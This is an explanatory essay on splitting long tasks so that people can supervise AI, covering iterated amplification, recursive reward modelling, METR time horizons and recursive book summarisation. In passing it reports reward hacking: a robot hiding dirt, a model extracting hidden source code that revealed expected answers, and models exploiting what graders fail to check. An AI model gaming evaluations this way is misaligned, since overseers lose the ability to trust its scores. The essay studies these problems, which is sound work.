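# Splitting long tasks into parts so that people can supervise AI on them

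## Why labels for long tasks come too late, and what splitting the task changes

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems well on tasks that people cannot judge directly or often enough. Developers train AI models partly on human judgments, which come slowly for some work. An editor needs days to assess a book-length manuscript, engineers may need weeks to review a large program, and nobody can score a five-year forecast until the five years are up. One proposed remedy is decomposition, which means splitting a long task into subtasks that a person can do or judge quickly, then combining the judgments on the parts into a judgment on the whole. Researchers have tried this since the late 2010s on material as different as toy algorithms and novels.

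Researchers call such tasks long-horizon, either because they take many steps that depend on one another or because their success can be judged only long after the work is done. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents (models that act over many steps, usually with software tools), defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions between its start and completion. By that definition, forecasting an election two years away is a very short task, since the forecaster only has to write down a number. But it is as awkward for training as a two-year building project, because neither result can be judged until two years have passed.

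### How a model learns from labels

A language model's parameters are a very large set of numbers that together determine how probable each possible output is for a given input. A label is a human judgement of an output or a demonstration of a good one, such as a grade, a choice between two answers, or a sample answer. The training program uses labels to shift the parameters slightly, so that outputs like the approved ones become more probable and outputs like the rejected ones less probable. Anything that marks some outputs as better than others during training is called a training signal, which includes both labels and automatic test results.

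A pass or fail on a forty-page report carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show which page led to the grade. Reviewers also disagree with each other and respond to irrelevant features such as length or a confident tone, so it takes many labels to identify the features people actually care about. To get more use out of a limited supply of labels, developers train a second model, called a reward model, on human judgements to predict which outputs people would prefer. It can grade far more outputs than any team could read, but training it also requires labels, and its predictions are dependable only on outputs that resemble the ones people labelled.

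Because of this last limitation, training has to happen in rounds. Once the parameters change, the model produces different outputs with different faults, which the old labels may not cover. For example, a model that has stopped inventing citations might start citing real papers that do not support its claims. Someone then has to label the new outputs. This cycle, in which the model attempts a task, someone judges the result, and training improves the model, is called the feedback loop. Its length limits how often developers can correct the model.

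### Labour and delay

Labels for long tasks take a lot of labour and arrive slowly, and spending more money solves only the first problem. Suppose, for illustration, that judging one attempt takes a reviewer three months, and that training needs 10,000 labels over twenty rounds. The labour comes to 2,500 person-years. A rich enough developer could hire 500 reviewers to produce each round's 500 labels in parallel, but each round would still last three months, and twenty rounds would take five years. Hiring 10,000 reviewers at once would finish the labelling in three months, but in a single round, so every label would judge the output of a model that had not yet improved.

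A label can also take little work to produce and still arrive late. An agronomist needs only ten minutes to read off the yield of a field that an AI system managed, but has to wait a whole season for the harvest first.

Splitting a long task shortens the delay more reliably than it reduces the labour. Suppose judging the output takes three months, or roughly 450 working hours. If reviewers divide it into 450 pieces that each take an hour to judge, and judge every piece, they save no labour, but 450 reviewers could finish in about an hour, plus the time to combine their verdicts. The labour falls only if judging a sample of the pieces is enough, or if labels on the pieces of one task help a reward model grade the pieces of the next. Both seem plausible in many domains. Labels on pieces also show where the fault is, which a single grade for the whole cannot do.

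### Why a verdict can be slow

Sometimes the only difficulty is that the output is long. Any competent reader could judge a 600-page technical history, but reading it would take two weeks. Splitting it among forty people leaves each of them only fifteen pages to read.

In other cases the judge lacks expertise. A patient can read a two-page treatment plan in minutes and still have no idea whether it is right. Judging it takes longer because the patient has to find a specialist or learn enough to do without one. Splitting helps here too, because it separates questions that any careful reader can settle, such as whether the cited trial reports this dose, from the few that need a cardiologist. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, defines scalable oversight in terms of this obstacle, as supervising systems that may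 outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The paper also shows that people can get help in ways other than splitting. Participants who answered exam questions and time-limited reading questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or they themselves did unaided.

The delay is hardest to shorten when the consequences have not happened yet. Even a large group of experts cannot observe next year's inflation today. Splitting the task shortens this wait only if someone can judge the parts in advance, for instance by checking the data and reasoning behind an inflation forecast before the year begins. This is known as process-based supervision. It judges whether each step looks right, while the developer wanted to know whether the outcome was good, and a forecast can turn out wrong even if every step looked right.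 Many tasks combine all these obstacles. A plan for developing a drug, for example, is long and technical, and its results in patients will not be known for years.

### What developers can do instead

The most obvious alternative is outcome-based supervision, which means waiting for the final result and rewarding the model for that. This works well where results come quickly, as in chess, where a program finishes a game in seconds and can play millions. It also rewards what people care about, so a persuasive but wrong answer earns no reward. For long tasks, the delay, five years in the example, is only part of the problem. If a project fails after a thousand steps, people can't tell from the failure alone which step caused it. Chen and colleagues find that throughout the literature they survey, a single reward or pass/fail check becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and researchers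 respond by creating denser signals for individual steps. They add a warning that also applies to splitting. If the signals used to train an agent and those used to evaluate it rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress, a mistake in those assumptions will bias both.

Another option is a proxy, something quick to measure that stands in for what is wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses this option and lists scalable oversight among five practical research problems for the field. It defines scalable oversight as the problem that arises when the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way to evaluate it, but evaluating it often is impractical. In its example of an office-cleaning robot, the real objective is how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the office in detail, and no user will do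 that for every training run. The designer therefore uses a quicker check, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can pass the dirt check by covering the mess. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Quick measures make it easier because they omit much of what a thorough inspection would catch.

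As a remedy, they suggested combining the two in what they call semi-supervised reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward). The agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, but developers still evaluate it on all of them. It therefore has to learn which quick measures predict the true reward, and when. The robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed evaluation fairly well, and later that visible dirt predicts the answer. Hiding a mess under the rug would break the link between the quick measure and the true reward, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. As a first experiment, Amodei and colleagues proposed giving the reward on a random 10% of attempts at simple control problems such as balancing a pole.

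The 10% rule would cut the 2,500 person-years calculated above to 250, though each true verdict would still take three months. Training could continue on the proxy in the meantime, but if the proxy had stopped tracking the real objective, nobody would find out until the next true verdict arrived.

Software offers good evidence of how far a respectable proxy can diverge from what it is meant to measure. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that uses automatic tests to score repairs to real open-source programs. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in March 2026 that the maintainers of those programs would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes written by recent AI agents. Models also exploit the scoring. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in one task extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

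The remaining alternative is to train on short tasks, where labels or automatic checks are easy to get, and hope that the skill carries over to long ones. There is some reason for this hope, since models that developers trained heavily on checkable problems have become much better at long pieces of work. How far the skill carries over is less clear. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify the answer, and cautioned that progress on other work may not have accelerated in the same way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a more direct test. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a job that calls for judgement, and its staff considered none of the results useful. But the article also reports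 that newer models have moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, so some skill does carry over, though late and incompletely. Developers also still have to wait for verdicts on long tasks to find out whether this approach has worked.

### Split, answer, recombine

To see how decomposition works, suppose a city asks an AI model whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and the model returns an eighty-page report recommending the switch. An official would need weeks to judge the recommendation properly.

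To decompose the task, a person, or a model under supervision, divides the question into smaller ones: what the buses cost, whether they can complete the winter routes on one charge, and whether the depots have enough power. Each of these is then divided again. For example, part of the cost question is whether the manufacturer's tender gives the price that the report quotes. A person can settle that in five minutes with the tender open. It is a leaf task, a subtask small enough to do or judge without further splitting. Composition then combines the answers, without anyone needing to hold all eighty pages in mind. Someone checks whether the answers about price, fleet size and maintenance add up to the total in the report, and then whether the recommendation follows from the totals for cost, range and power.

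The same tree of questions can also be used to produce the report. A model or a person answers the questions at the bottom of the tree, and others combine the answers. Iterated amplification, proposed in 2018, uses answers that people and models build this way as a training signal. Both uses of the tree depend on three assumptions, any of which can fail for the bus report.

For splitting to help, a person must be able to judge the parts. A tender price is easy to check, but whether a forecast of passenger numbers is reasonable may be as hard to judge as the original question, and dividing it further might only produce smaller questions that nobody can answer either. The judgements also have to be very reliable when there are many of them. If the conclusion depends on 100 of the smallest parts, and reviewers judge each one correctly 99% of the time with independent errors, they get all 100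 right with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Some arguments can tolerate a few errors, but a financial total or a proof may not.

Reviewers must also be able to judge the parts separately. The chapter on cost might assume 200 buses while the chapter on timetables assumes 240, and a reviewer who sees only one chapter will miss the inconsistency. Giving each reviewer more context reduces the risk, but it also lengthens the leaf tasks, which splitting was meant to keep short.

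The third assumption is that if the parts are sound, the whole is sound too. The report could omit that the lease on the main depot ends next year, even if every claim in it is true and every pair of chapters is consistent. No leaf question covers an omission unless whoever wrote the questions thought of it. This assumption seems to me the most troublesome of the three for open-ended work, but much less troublesome for a calculation, where the rules of arithmetic fix what the parts are and how they combine.

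Amodei and colleagues had suggested a mechanical version of the same idea in 2016, hierarchical reinforcement learning. A top-level agent takes a small number of abstract actions over long periods. It delegates each one to a sub-agent, which may delegate further, until agents at the bottom take elementary actions. For the cleaning robot, the levels might be "tidy the kitchen", "clear the table" and a movement of the arm. Each agent receives a synthetic reward from the level above for completing its piece. The lower-level agents therefore get frequent feedback even when the true reward is rare, and the top-level agent may manage with rare rewards because it doesn't need to learn the details.

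This divides the work among machines, but it does not by itself give people anything easier to judge. The top-level agent still has to wait a long time for the whole task to be judged. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that sub-agents may act against the real goals of the agent above them, just as that agent may act against the goals of its human designers. When a task is split for oversight, by contrast, an overseer (a person, or a person with AI assistance) judges the parts.

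### How long the tasks have become

In 2016 the cleaning robot was fictional, and few AI systems could do anything that took a person long to check. METR's measurements give an idea of how much has changed. Its time horizon for a model is the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which the model has an even chance of success. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, takes the average time of those who succeed, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. In one common form the curve is

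p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If k were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and METR (2026) puts the doubling time in its original data, from 2019 to 2025, at around seven months. The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports a doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A three-month task takes 450 hours, which is a little over four doublings from 27. If the pace held, horizons would reach that length in about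 fifteen months, enough time for only five rounds of training on verdicts that each take three months.

Task length here means the hours a person would need. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a reviewer may face work that would take a person several days but that a model produced in an afternoon. Human review then becomes the slow part of the feedback loop.

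The trend looks more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is evidence against reading the early part of the trend as steady progress. It matters less for recent models, because beyond 30 minutes Fithian's relation between human time and difficulty is close to the regular one that METR assumed.

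METR has run into the problem its figures illustrate. In the task suite it released in January 2026, it measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work.

A larger reservation is that METR's original suite consists of self-contained jobs with clear criteria that a computer can score, while most paid work is messier. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, and fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running trained models). These tasks are far shorter than 27 hours. The gap is some reassurance about how much unsupervised work models can take on today, but it appears on the tasks that can't be scored automatically,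 for which developers would need human labels.

METR's definition of a long task also gives a reason to doubt that splitting can supply those labels. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them side by side. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A reviewer who sees only one of those repairs may be unable to tell whether it was a good idea.

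## Iterated amplification: building a training signal from subproblems

Iterated amplification allows for subtasks that depend on one another, like the repairs in a debugging job. To answer a question, a person asks the model one subquestion at a time, reads each answer before choosing the next subquestion, and combines the answers at the end. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for tasks "beyond human scale", which no single person can perform or judge.

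One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a public transport system. A developer could train a model to predict how such systems turn out, but each new data point would take ten years. With amplification, a person asks the model which design is more useful, which costs more and what might go wrong with each, then weighs the answers.

OpenAI's short account of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), assumes that a person can identify the smaller parts of a piece of the task and can do the smallest parts, the leaf tasks, unaided. If the task is to defend a computer network, a leaf task might be to decide whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

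### The training loop

The method uses an overseer, H, and a model, X. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for H and several copies of X working on a question together. If this team answers better than X does alone, its answers can serve as labels for X. Training X to give the team's answer without the team's help is called distillation. H then works with copies of the improved X, so the team can answer harder questions and produce new labels for training X.

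H would still have to take part in every training example, so the method adds a model, H′, that learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers.

```
X  = the model, which starts by answering at random
H′ = a second model, which will imitate the overseer H

repeat:
    1. Take a question Q.
       For i = 1 to k:
           H chooses a subquestion Q_i, having seen the answers so far
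           X answers it, giving A_i
       H answers Q in the light of A_1 ... A_k, giving A
       Save every choice that H made

    2. Train H′ to predict H's saved choices

    3. Take many more questions
       Answer each as in step 1, with H′ in place of H
       Save each pair (Q, A)

    4. Train X to give A when it sees only Q
```

In the experiments, these steps ran at the same time. H′ has to keep learning because X's answers change and H may respond to good answers differently from bad ones.

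The procedure resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. A search through possible moves finds better play than the program's first guess, and the program learns to guess what the search found. But the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas amplification has no outside score. Only the way H splits questions and weighs the replies defines a good answer. If H habitually forgets to ask about maintenance, X will learn to leave it out of transport plans.

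Training also discards the tree of subquestions. X may reach its answers by quite different means, which makes it fast, but a reviewer cannot learn how the finished model reasons by inspecting the tree.

### Two rounds on a small example

The simplest task in the 2018 experiments is called permutation powering. A permutation, σ, sends each item in a list to another item, and the question is where you end up after k steps. Suppose the permutation of six numbers is

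1 → 4 → 2 → 6 → 3 → 5 → 1

H can look up any single step and always gets the right answer. For longer journeys H follows a fixed rule, which halves the distance and adds one step if the distance is odd:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))  and  σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

In the first round, H works out where two steps from 1 lead by looking up 1 → 4 and 4 → 2, and answers 2. For two steps from 2, H looks up 2 → 6 and 6 → 3, and answers 3. X trains on many such question-answer pairs, drawn from many different permutations, until it can answer two-step and three-step questions directly. Before then, a four-step question would be useless for training, because H would split it into two-step questions and X would answer those at random.

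In the second round, H is asked where four steps from 1 lead. H first asks X where two steps from 1 lead, and X, now trained, answers 2. H then asks where two steps from 2 lead, and X answers 3. H therefore answers 3, and X is then trained to give that answer to the four-step question without asking any subquestions.

A third round extends this to 15 steps and a fifth to 63. H never needs more than three subquestions, whereas fully decomposing a 63-step question with the rule would take 63 separate lookups.

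### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five such tasks. A program they wrote by hand replaced the human overseer. It had access only to isolated facts about each problem, such as a single link in a network, while X received the whole problem. They began with problems of size 8 and raised the size towards 64 whenever X matched its training answers at least 85% of the time.

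| Task | What X had to answer | Queries to the overseer program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where up to 63 steps lead | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined through earlier variables | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of one-way links | 24,000 |
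| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

For comparison, OpenAI's researchers trained the same kind of model on the true answers. This model needed tens of millions of examples, roughly a thousand for every query that amplification made to the overseer. Amplification took modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, but it learned all five tasks. The experiments therefore met OpenAI's stated aim of matching ordinary training while using less information.

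At five minutes each, a person would have needed 2,000 hours, a little over a person-year, to answer the 24,000 shortest-path queries. That would be affordable, and the person could answer every query without waiting for an outcome. However, Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more queries, because H′ would have to imitate a person's judgement instead of a short program.

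### From toy tasks to real ones

X learns from answers that it helped to produce, so training could easily have become circular or collapsed. In the experiments, training remained stable, partly because the team used an average of recent versions of X, which made the target change more slowly.

The experiments could not show whether people can split real questions, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers already had a correct decomposition for every task. Their program always applied it correctly, and the elementary questions always received true answers. The researchers could also compare X with an answer key and see that the method had worked. For the transport system, planners will disagree about how to divide the question, and no one will know the right answer for ten years. Later trials used people as overseers, and the results were less encouraging.

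The training questions were also easier to choose than they would be in practice. X can only help with subquestions like those it has practised, so the training set has to cover everything that H might ask. With permutations, the halving rule determines those questions in advance, but a transport planner may ask one that nobody foresaw.

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless thought that decomposition would probably work for complex tasks, because it doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of X together do 10% better than one copy, X can still learn from them. Organisations of people often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting aims. Copies of X trained only to answer the question should not have these problems. But a team's answer can be longer and more persuasive without being more accurate, and without an answer key, X would still learn from it.

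*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026) points out a further difficulty for research questions without clear criteria: the subquestions still call for judgement, and existing methods cannot recombine answers that are uncertain and correlated. Forecasts of a tram line's passengers and of its revenue, for example, may both be wrong because they rest on the same estimate of population growth.

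The requirement that the team do better than the model alone can be written as a formula. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, studied a similar loop in which a supplied split and, in most of their tasks, a fixed rule for combining answers replaced the overseer. Let ε be the share of combined answers in which the model got at least one part wrong, and ξ the share that would be wrong even if every part were right. The combined answers are better labels than the model's own direct answers whenever

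ε + ξ < the model's error rate when it answers the whole question directly

The labels can therefore contain many mistakes and still be useful, as long as the model makes more mistakes when it answers the whole question directly. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a wrong answer to one part does not always make the final answer wrong.

The accuracy that iterated amplification reaches depends heavily on the model's initial accuracy. In one task the model had to find routes through a chain of rooms, and each round added another room. After twelve rounds, a model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on chains of two to thirteen rooms, while one that began at 79.9% averaged 19.4%.

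Shin and colleagues also tested a task closer to what people do with computers. A small language model learned 119 text-processing commands individually, then trained on sequences of two to four commands. The loop built these sequences by joining the model's answers for the separate steps. On test sequences of two to six commands, the model averaged 88% when all the commands had appeared in training sequences and 46% when none had, although it had learned each of them individually. The same model made little progress when it trained on its own attempts at whole sequences.

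These results support the central idea of amplification on tasks less artificial than permutations. But the experimenters still supplied the splits and could check the answers by running the commands.

### Helpers that evaluate

Amplification needs a team that can produce a good answer for the model to copy, which is hard when the answer is a novel. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modelling, which uses the helpers to evaluate answers instead of producing them. The new model writes the novel by itself, and older models help a person grade it.

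People first use an ordinary reward model to train a model, A₁, on a task they can judge unaided, such as summarising a plot. A₁ then helps them grade a second model, A₂, on a harder task, and each later model helps them evaluate the next. To help a person grade a fantasy novel, for example, helper models might summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The person's grade then trains the reward model for the model that wrote the novel.

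Leike and colleagues describe their method as an instance of iterated amplification in which the model trains on a learned reward instead of copying answers. A model that copies its team's answers will do about as well as the team, but one trained on a reward might write a better novel than any of the people or helpers could, as long as they recognise it as better. It will also learn to exploit whatever they fail to check, so omissions are even more dangerous here than in the bus report. If the helpers cover plot, grammar and character, nothing stops the model from copying whole chapters out of an existing book. Leike and colleagues suggest that one model could propose the list of things to check and another could point out what is missing.

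The method also assumes that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it, which is often true. For example, finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once can require an enormous search, while checking a proposed trip is quick. But evaluating the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as producing it, since judging whether "yes" is right means answering the question. Leike and colleagues think evaluation is again the easier task if the model has to explain its answer, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to invent.

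Delayed effects remain a problem. Leike and colleagues list them among the reasons people cannot judge an outcome directly, and give the example of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. A helper can report on how the gene will spread, but that report is only another prediction.

Researchers have tested the first step of this scheme, in which one helper assists one person. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), labellers who could read a model's criticisms of an answer found more flaws in it. They took only slightly longer, mostly because they had more to write down. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time, but the models also reported bugs that did not exist. People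 working with a model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, which is a reason to keep a person involved.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) found that people evaluated answers more effectively by judging a criticism of a criticism than by assessing the answer directly. All three experiments concern the quality of the evaluation. They don't show what happens when developers train a long series of models this way, in particular whether one helper's mistakes grow larger in the next, a danger that also arose in the experiment with whole books.

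### Training a model to do the splitting

Seven years after the original proposal, Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, knew of no state-of-the-art system trained by iterated amplification. They attribute this to the cost of having a person split every task. H′ should reduce that cost considerably, since it splits most of the questions itself. But H′ can only imitate splits that people already know how to make, and Dung and Mai add that some tasks may be too complex for anyone to split. Another likely reason for the lack of such systems is that amplification was designed to teach a model abilities and good behaviour together, whereas developers now get most of a model's abilities from pretraining on text and adjust its behaviour afterwards.

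Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, propose training a model to do the splitting. This model, which they call the planner, may be far more capable than people. It divides a hard task into subtasks and passes them to a weaker model of roughly human ability, which solves each one and judges whether the solution is acceptable. The planner then assembles the pieces, and an automatic verifier checks whether the complete answer is correct. The planner's reward is

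R + r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

where R is the verifier's score for the whole and each r is the weaker model's score for one part. People regularly retrain the weaker model on their own judgements, so that if their values change, the scores change too.

In this scheme, the complete solution is judged only for correctness, not for whether it is acceptable. Mai and colleagues therefore rely on what they call part-to-complete generalisation, the hypothesis that a planner whose parts accord with human values will learn to combine them in a way that also accords with those values. They illustrate how this could fail with an AI agent that has to book a restaurant for a group. One subtask is to ask a guest for preferred restaurants, another is to find a restaurant that suits everyone, and a third is to book a table. Each subtask is harmless. In a good plan, the agent asks all the guests, finds a restaurant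 that suits everyone and makes one booking. In a bad plan, it uses the same subtasks but books a table at every restaurant that anyone mentions before looking for one that suits everyone.

They suggest three ways of making such plans less likely. The planner could be limited to simple structures. For example, a ban on loops within loops would have prevented the surplus bookings. The planner could keep the subtasks as large as the weaker model can handle, because very small subtasks leave more of the important decisions to the assembly. Or it could summarise the finished plan for the weaker model to judge, though that judgement would be imperfect.

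The proposal has two further weaknesses. It requires a verifier for the complete answer, which is missing when a task takes ten years to show results. The formula also adds up the scores for the parts, so a planner could raise its total score by dividing a task into many trivial subtasks that each score well. Averaging the scores would remove that incentive.

None of this has yet produced an experimental result. The project page for *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, from the University of Bonn's mAI alignment lab, lists the position paper and a talk. Mai's slides for *Towards Scalable Alignment of Reasoning Models* list the next steps as designing a benchmark for part-to-complete generalisation and then implementing the method.

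Models can be trained to split tasks. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) describes a small model that learned from GPT-4's splits of programming solutions and then produced splits that helped supervisors more than GPT-4's ordinary ones. For *JHiMA-WebRL* (2026), researchers trained one model to divide long website tasks into subtasks and another to carry them out, also starting from a teacher model's splits. Neither project measured whether the whole result is acceptable when each part is.

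The nearest evidence comes from another task, in which Shin and colleagues had a model learn to add long numbers by adding short blocks of digits and writing the results side by side. Since 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, the rule correctly gives 1133 + 2244 = 3377. But it fails when one block's sum carries into the next. From 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, it gives 1160 + 2245 = 33105 instead of 3405. Training on labels produced by this rule helped at first and then made the model worse. When the researchers removed every example with a carry between blocks, the model improved again. It also learned to handle those carries, presumably from the ones it had seen inside blocks.

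A similar filter did not help when the task was to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The combining rule compared the longest runs in the two halves, so it never produced a correct label when a longer run crossed the middle. The model's accuracy on such runs fell almost to zero once they were three symbols longer than the longest run in either half. The model had already practised something similar to carries between blocks, but these runs required answers longer than any in its combined labels.

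## Summarising whole books from summaries of passages

The first large trial of decomposition with human overseers used novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise entire books, using training labels from people who read only a few pages at a time. Their method is related to, but simpler than, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. A fixed program splits each book, and training starts with the smallest parts.

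### A tree of summaries

GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at once, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. A program therefore split each book into about 200 passages of roughly 450 words, at paragraph or chapter breaks where possible. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left.

| Level | Tasks per book | What the model reads | Maximum length of the summary |
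|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaf tasks) | about 200 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| 1 | about 20 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | 192 tokens |
| 2 | a few | up to 8 summaries from level 1 | 384 tokens |
| 3 | 1 | up to 8 summaries from level 2 | 384 tokens |

A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense without the beginning. The model therefore also received the summaries of earlier text at the same level, or as many of the latest ones as would fit. For example, when it summarised pages 5 and 6, it received those pages and the end of its summaries of pages 1 to 4. It never received anything from later in the book.

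Every task in the tree is to summarise some text, so one model could do them all. The tree also remains available afterwards, whereas training by iterated amplification discards it. A reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can therefore often trace it back to the passage it came from.

### Labels on single summaries

To collect a label, the researchers picked one task from the tree and had their best existing model write all the summaries beneath it. A labeller read the resulting text and either wrote a summary of it or chose the better of two that the model had written. The model first learned to imitate the labellers' own summaries, which is known as behavioural cloning. The choices then served to train a reward model, which gives each summary a score, r. It learns scores that satisfy

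log( p / (1 − p) ) = r(A) − r(B)

where p is the probability that a labeller prefers summary A to summary B. If A scores one point more than B, for instance, labellers should prefer it about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trained the model to write summaries with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version that imitated people. Some drift got through anyway. When the researchers built each round of reinforcement learning on the last, the model at one point strongly favoured summaries that opened with somebody "reflecting". They went back to starting each round from the latest imitation model.

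Comparisons were a good use of labellers' time because each took about a third as long as writing a summary. A small model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons also summarised passages clearly better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries. With half as much data, the two approaches performed about equally well.

Labellers had instructions to consider coverage, accuracy and coherence, and at higher levels whether the summary described larger themes instead of listing events. But they judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which above the bottom level was a set of the model's own summaries. If one of those included a wedding that never happened, the best summary at the next level would include it too, and a labeller following the instructions would approve it.

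Rewards did not pass between tasks either. Reinforcement learning treated each summary as a separate attempt, so a bad summary of the whole book did not lower the reward for the passage summaries that caused it. These two choices kept the feedback loop short, but meant that no training label measured whether the final summary matched the book.

Wu and colleagues would have preferred labellers to judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower-level summaries as an aid and checking the original text when something looked wrong. A label on the final summary would then have measured what the researchers wanted. But GPT-3 could not take in enough text for this, and the approach would have made the labellers' work harder.

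### What splitting saved

Labellers needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour to summarise it. The researchers estimated that labelling whole books would have cost over 50 times more per data point than labelling single tasks from the tree. In the time it took to collect 100,000 labels, labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 books.

The method saves time because people label only a sample of each tree. Writing a summary of one passage took about 6.5 minutes, so writing all 200 for a book would take almost 22 hours, longer than reading and summarising the book the ordinary way. Sampling works because training on passages from one book helps the model with passages from others. The figure of 50 also depends on getting only one label from each reading of a book. Someone who has just spent 12 hours on a novel could compare several model summaries of it, which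 would make the saving considerably smaller but not eliminate it.

### The test on 40 new books

For the test, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the review site Goodreads, none of which GPT-3 could have seen in training. Two labellers read each book in full, and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Because these labellers had read the whole book, their ratings provided a ground truth that the training labels lacked. The researchers tested models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, some trained by imitation alone and others with reinforcement learning as well.

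According to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), the average human summary scored about 6. Just over 5% of the best large model's summaries matched that score and just over 15% scored 5, but the model's average was far below the human one. Reinforcement learning clearly improved on imitation in the large model, with a smaller gain in the small one.

Many of the summaries read like lists of events, and the model often confused characters. The labellers gave a 2 to one summary of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*. In that summary, a girl called Mo dies in a crash and later notices her mother standing alone at a wedding. The girl who dies in the book is Mo's friend Finn, who watches over the survivors as a ghost.

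The results look better on BookSum, an existing collection of books with human-written summaries. Summaries are scored automatically by how closely they resemble the human ones. On ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, the best large model scored 43.2, against 39.5 for the best earlier system. A program that picked sentences from the book with access to the human summary scored 46.6. On BERTScore, which compares meaning, OpenAI's large models scored about 0.18, against 0.06 for the earlier system and 0.08 for the sentence-picking program.

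These were the best results anyone had reported on BookSum, but they are weaker evidence than the ratings. The final summaries were much shorter than the human-written ones, so the researchers joined together the summaries from one level below the top and submitted those instead. This means the scores don't measure the last step of composition. GPT-3's training data may also have included some of the books. When the researchers gave it a *Harry Potter* text in which many characters had been renamed, it still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort".

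### Labels from the top of the tree

Training began with the first passages of each book, then moved to the "first subtree" (the opening 10 to 13 passages and the one summary that combines them), and finally to the full tree. The first subtree covers only about a twentieth of a typical book. Yet the large model trained only on first subtrees did about as well on whole books as the one trained on full trees, and scored slightly higher on ROUGE.

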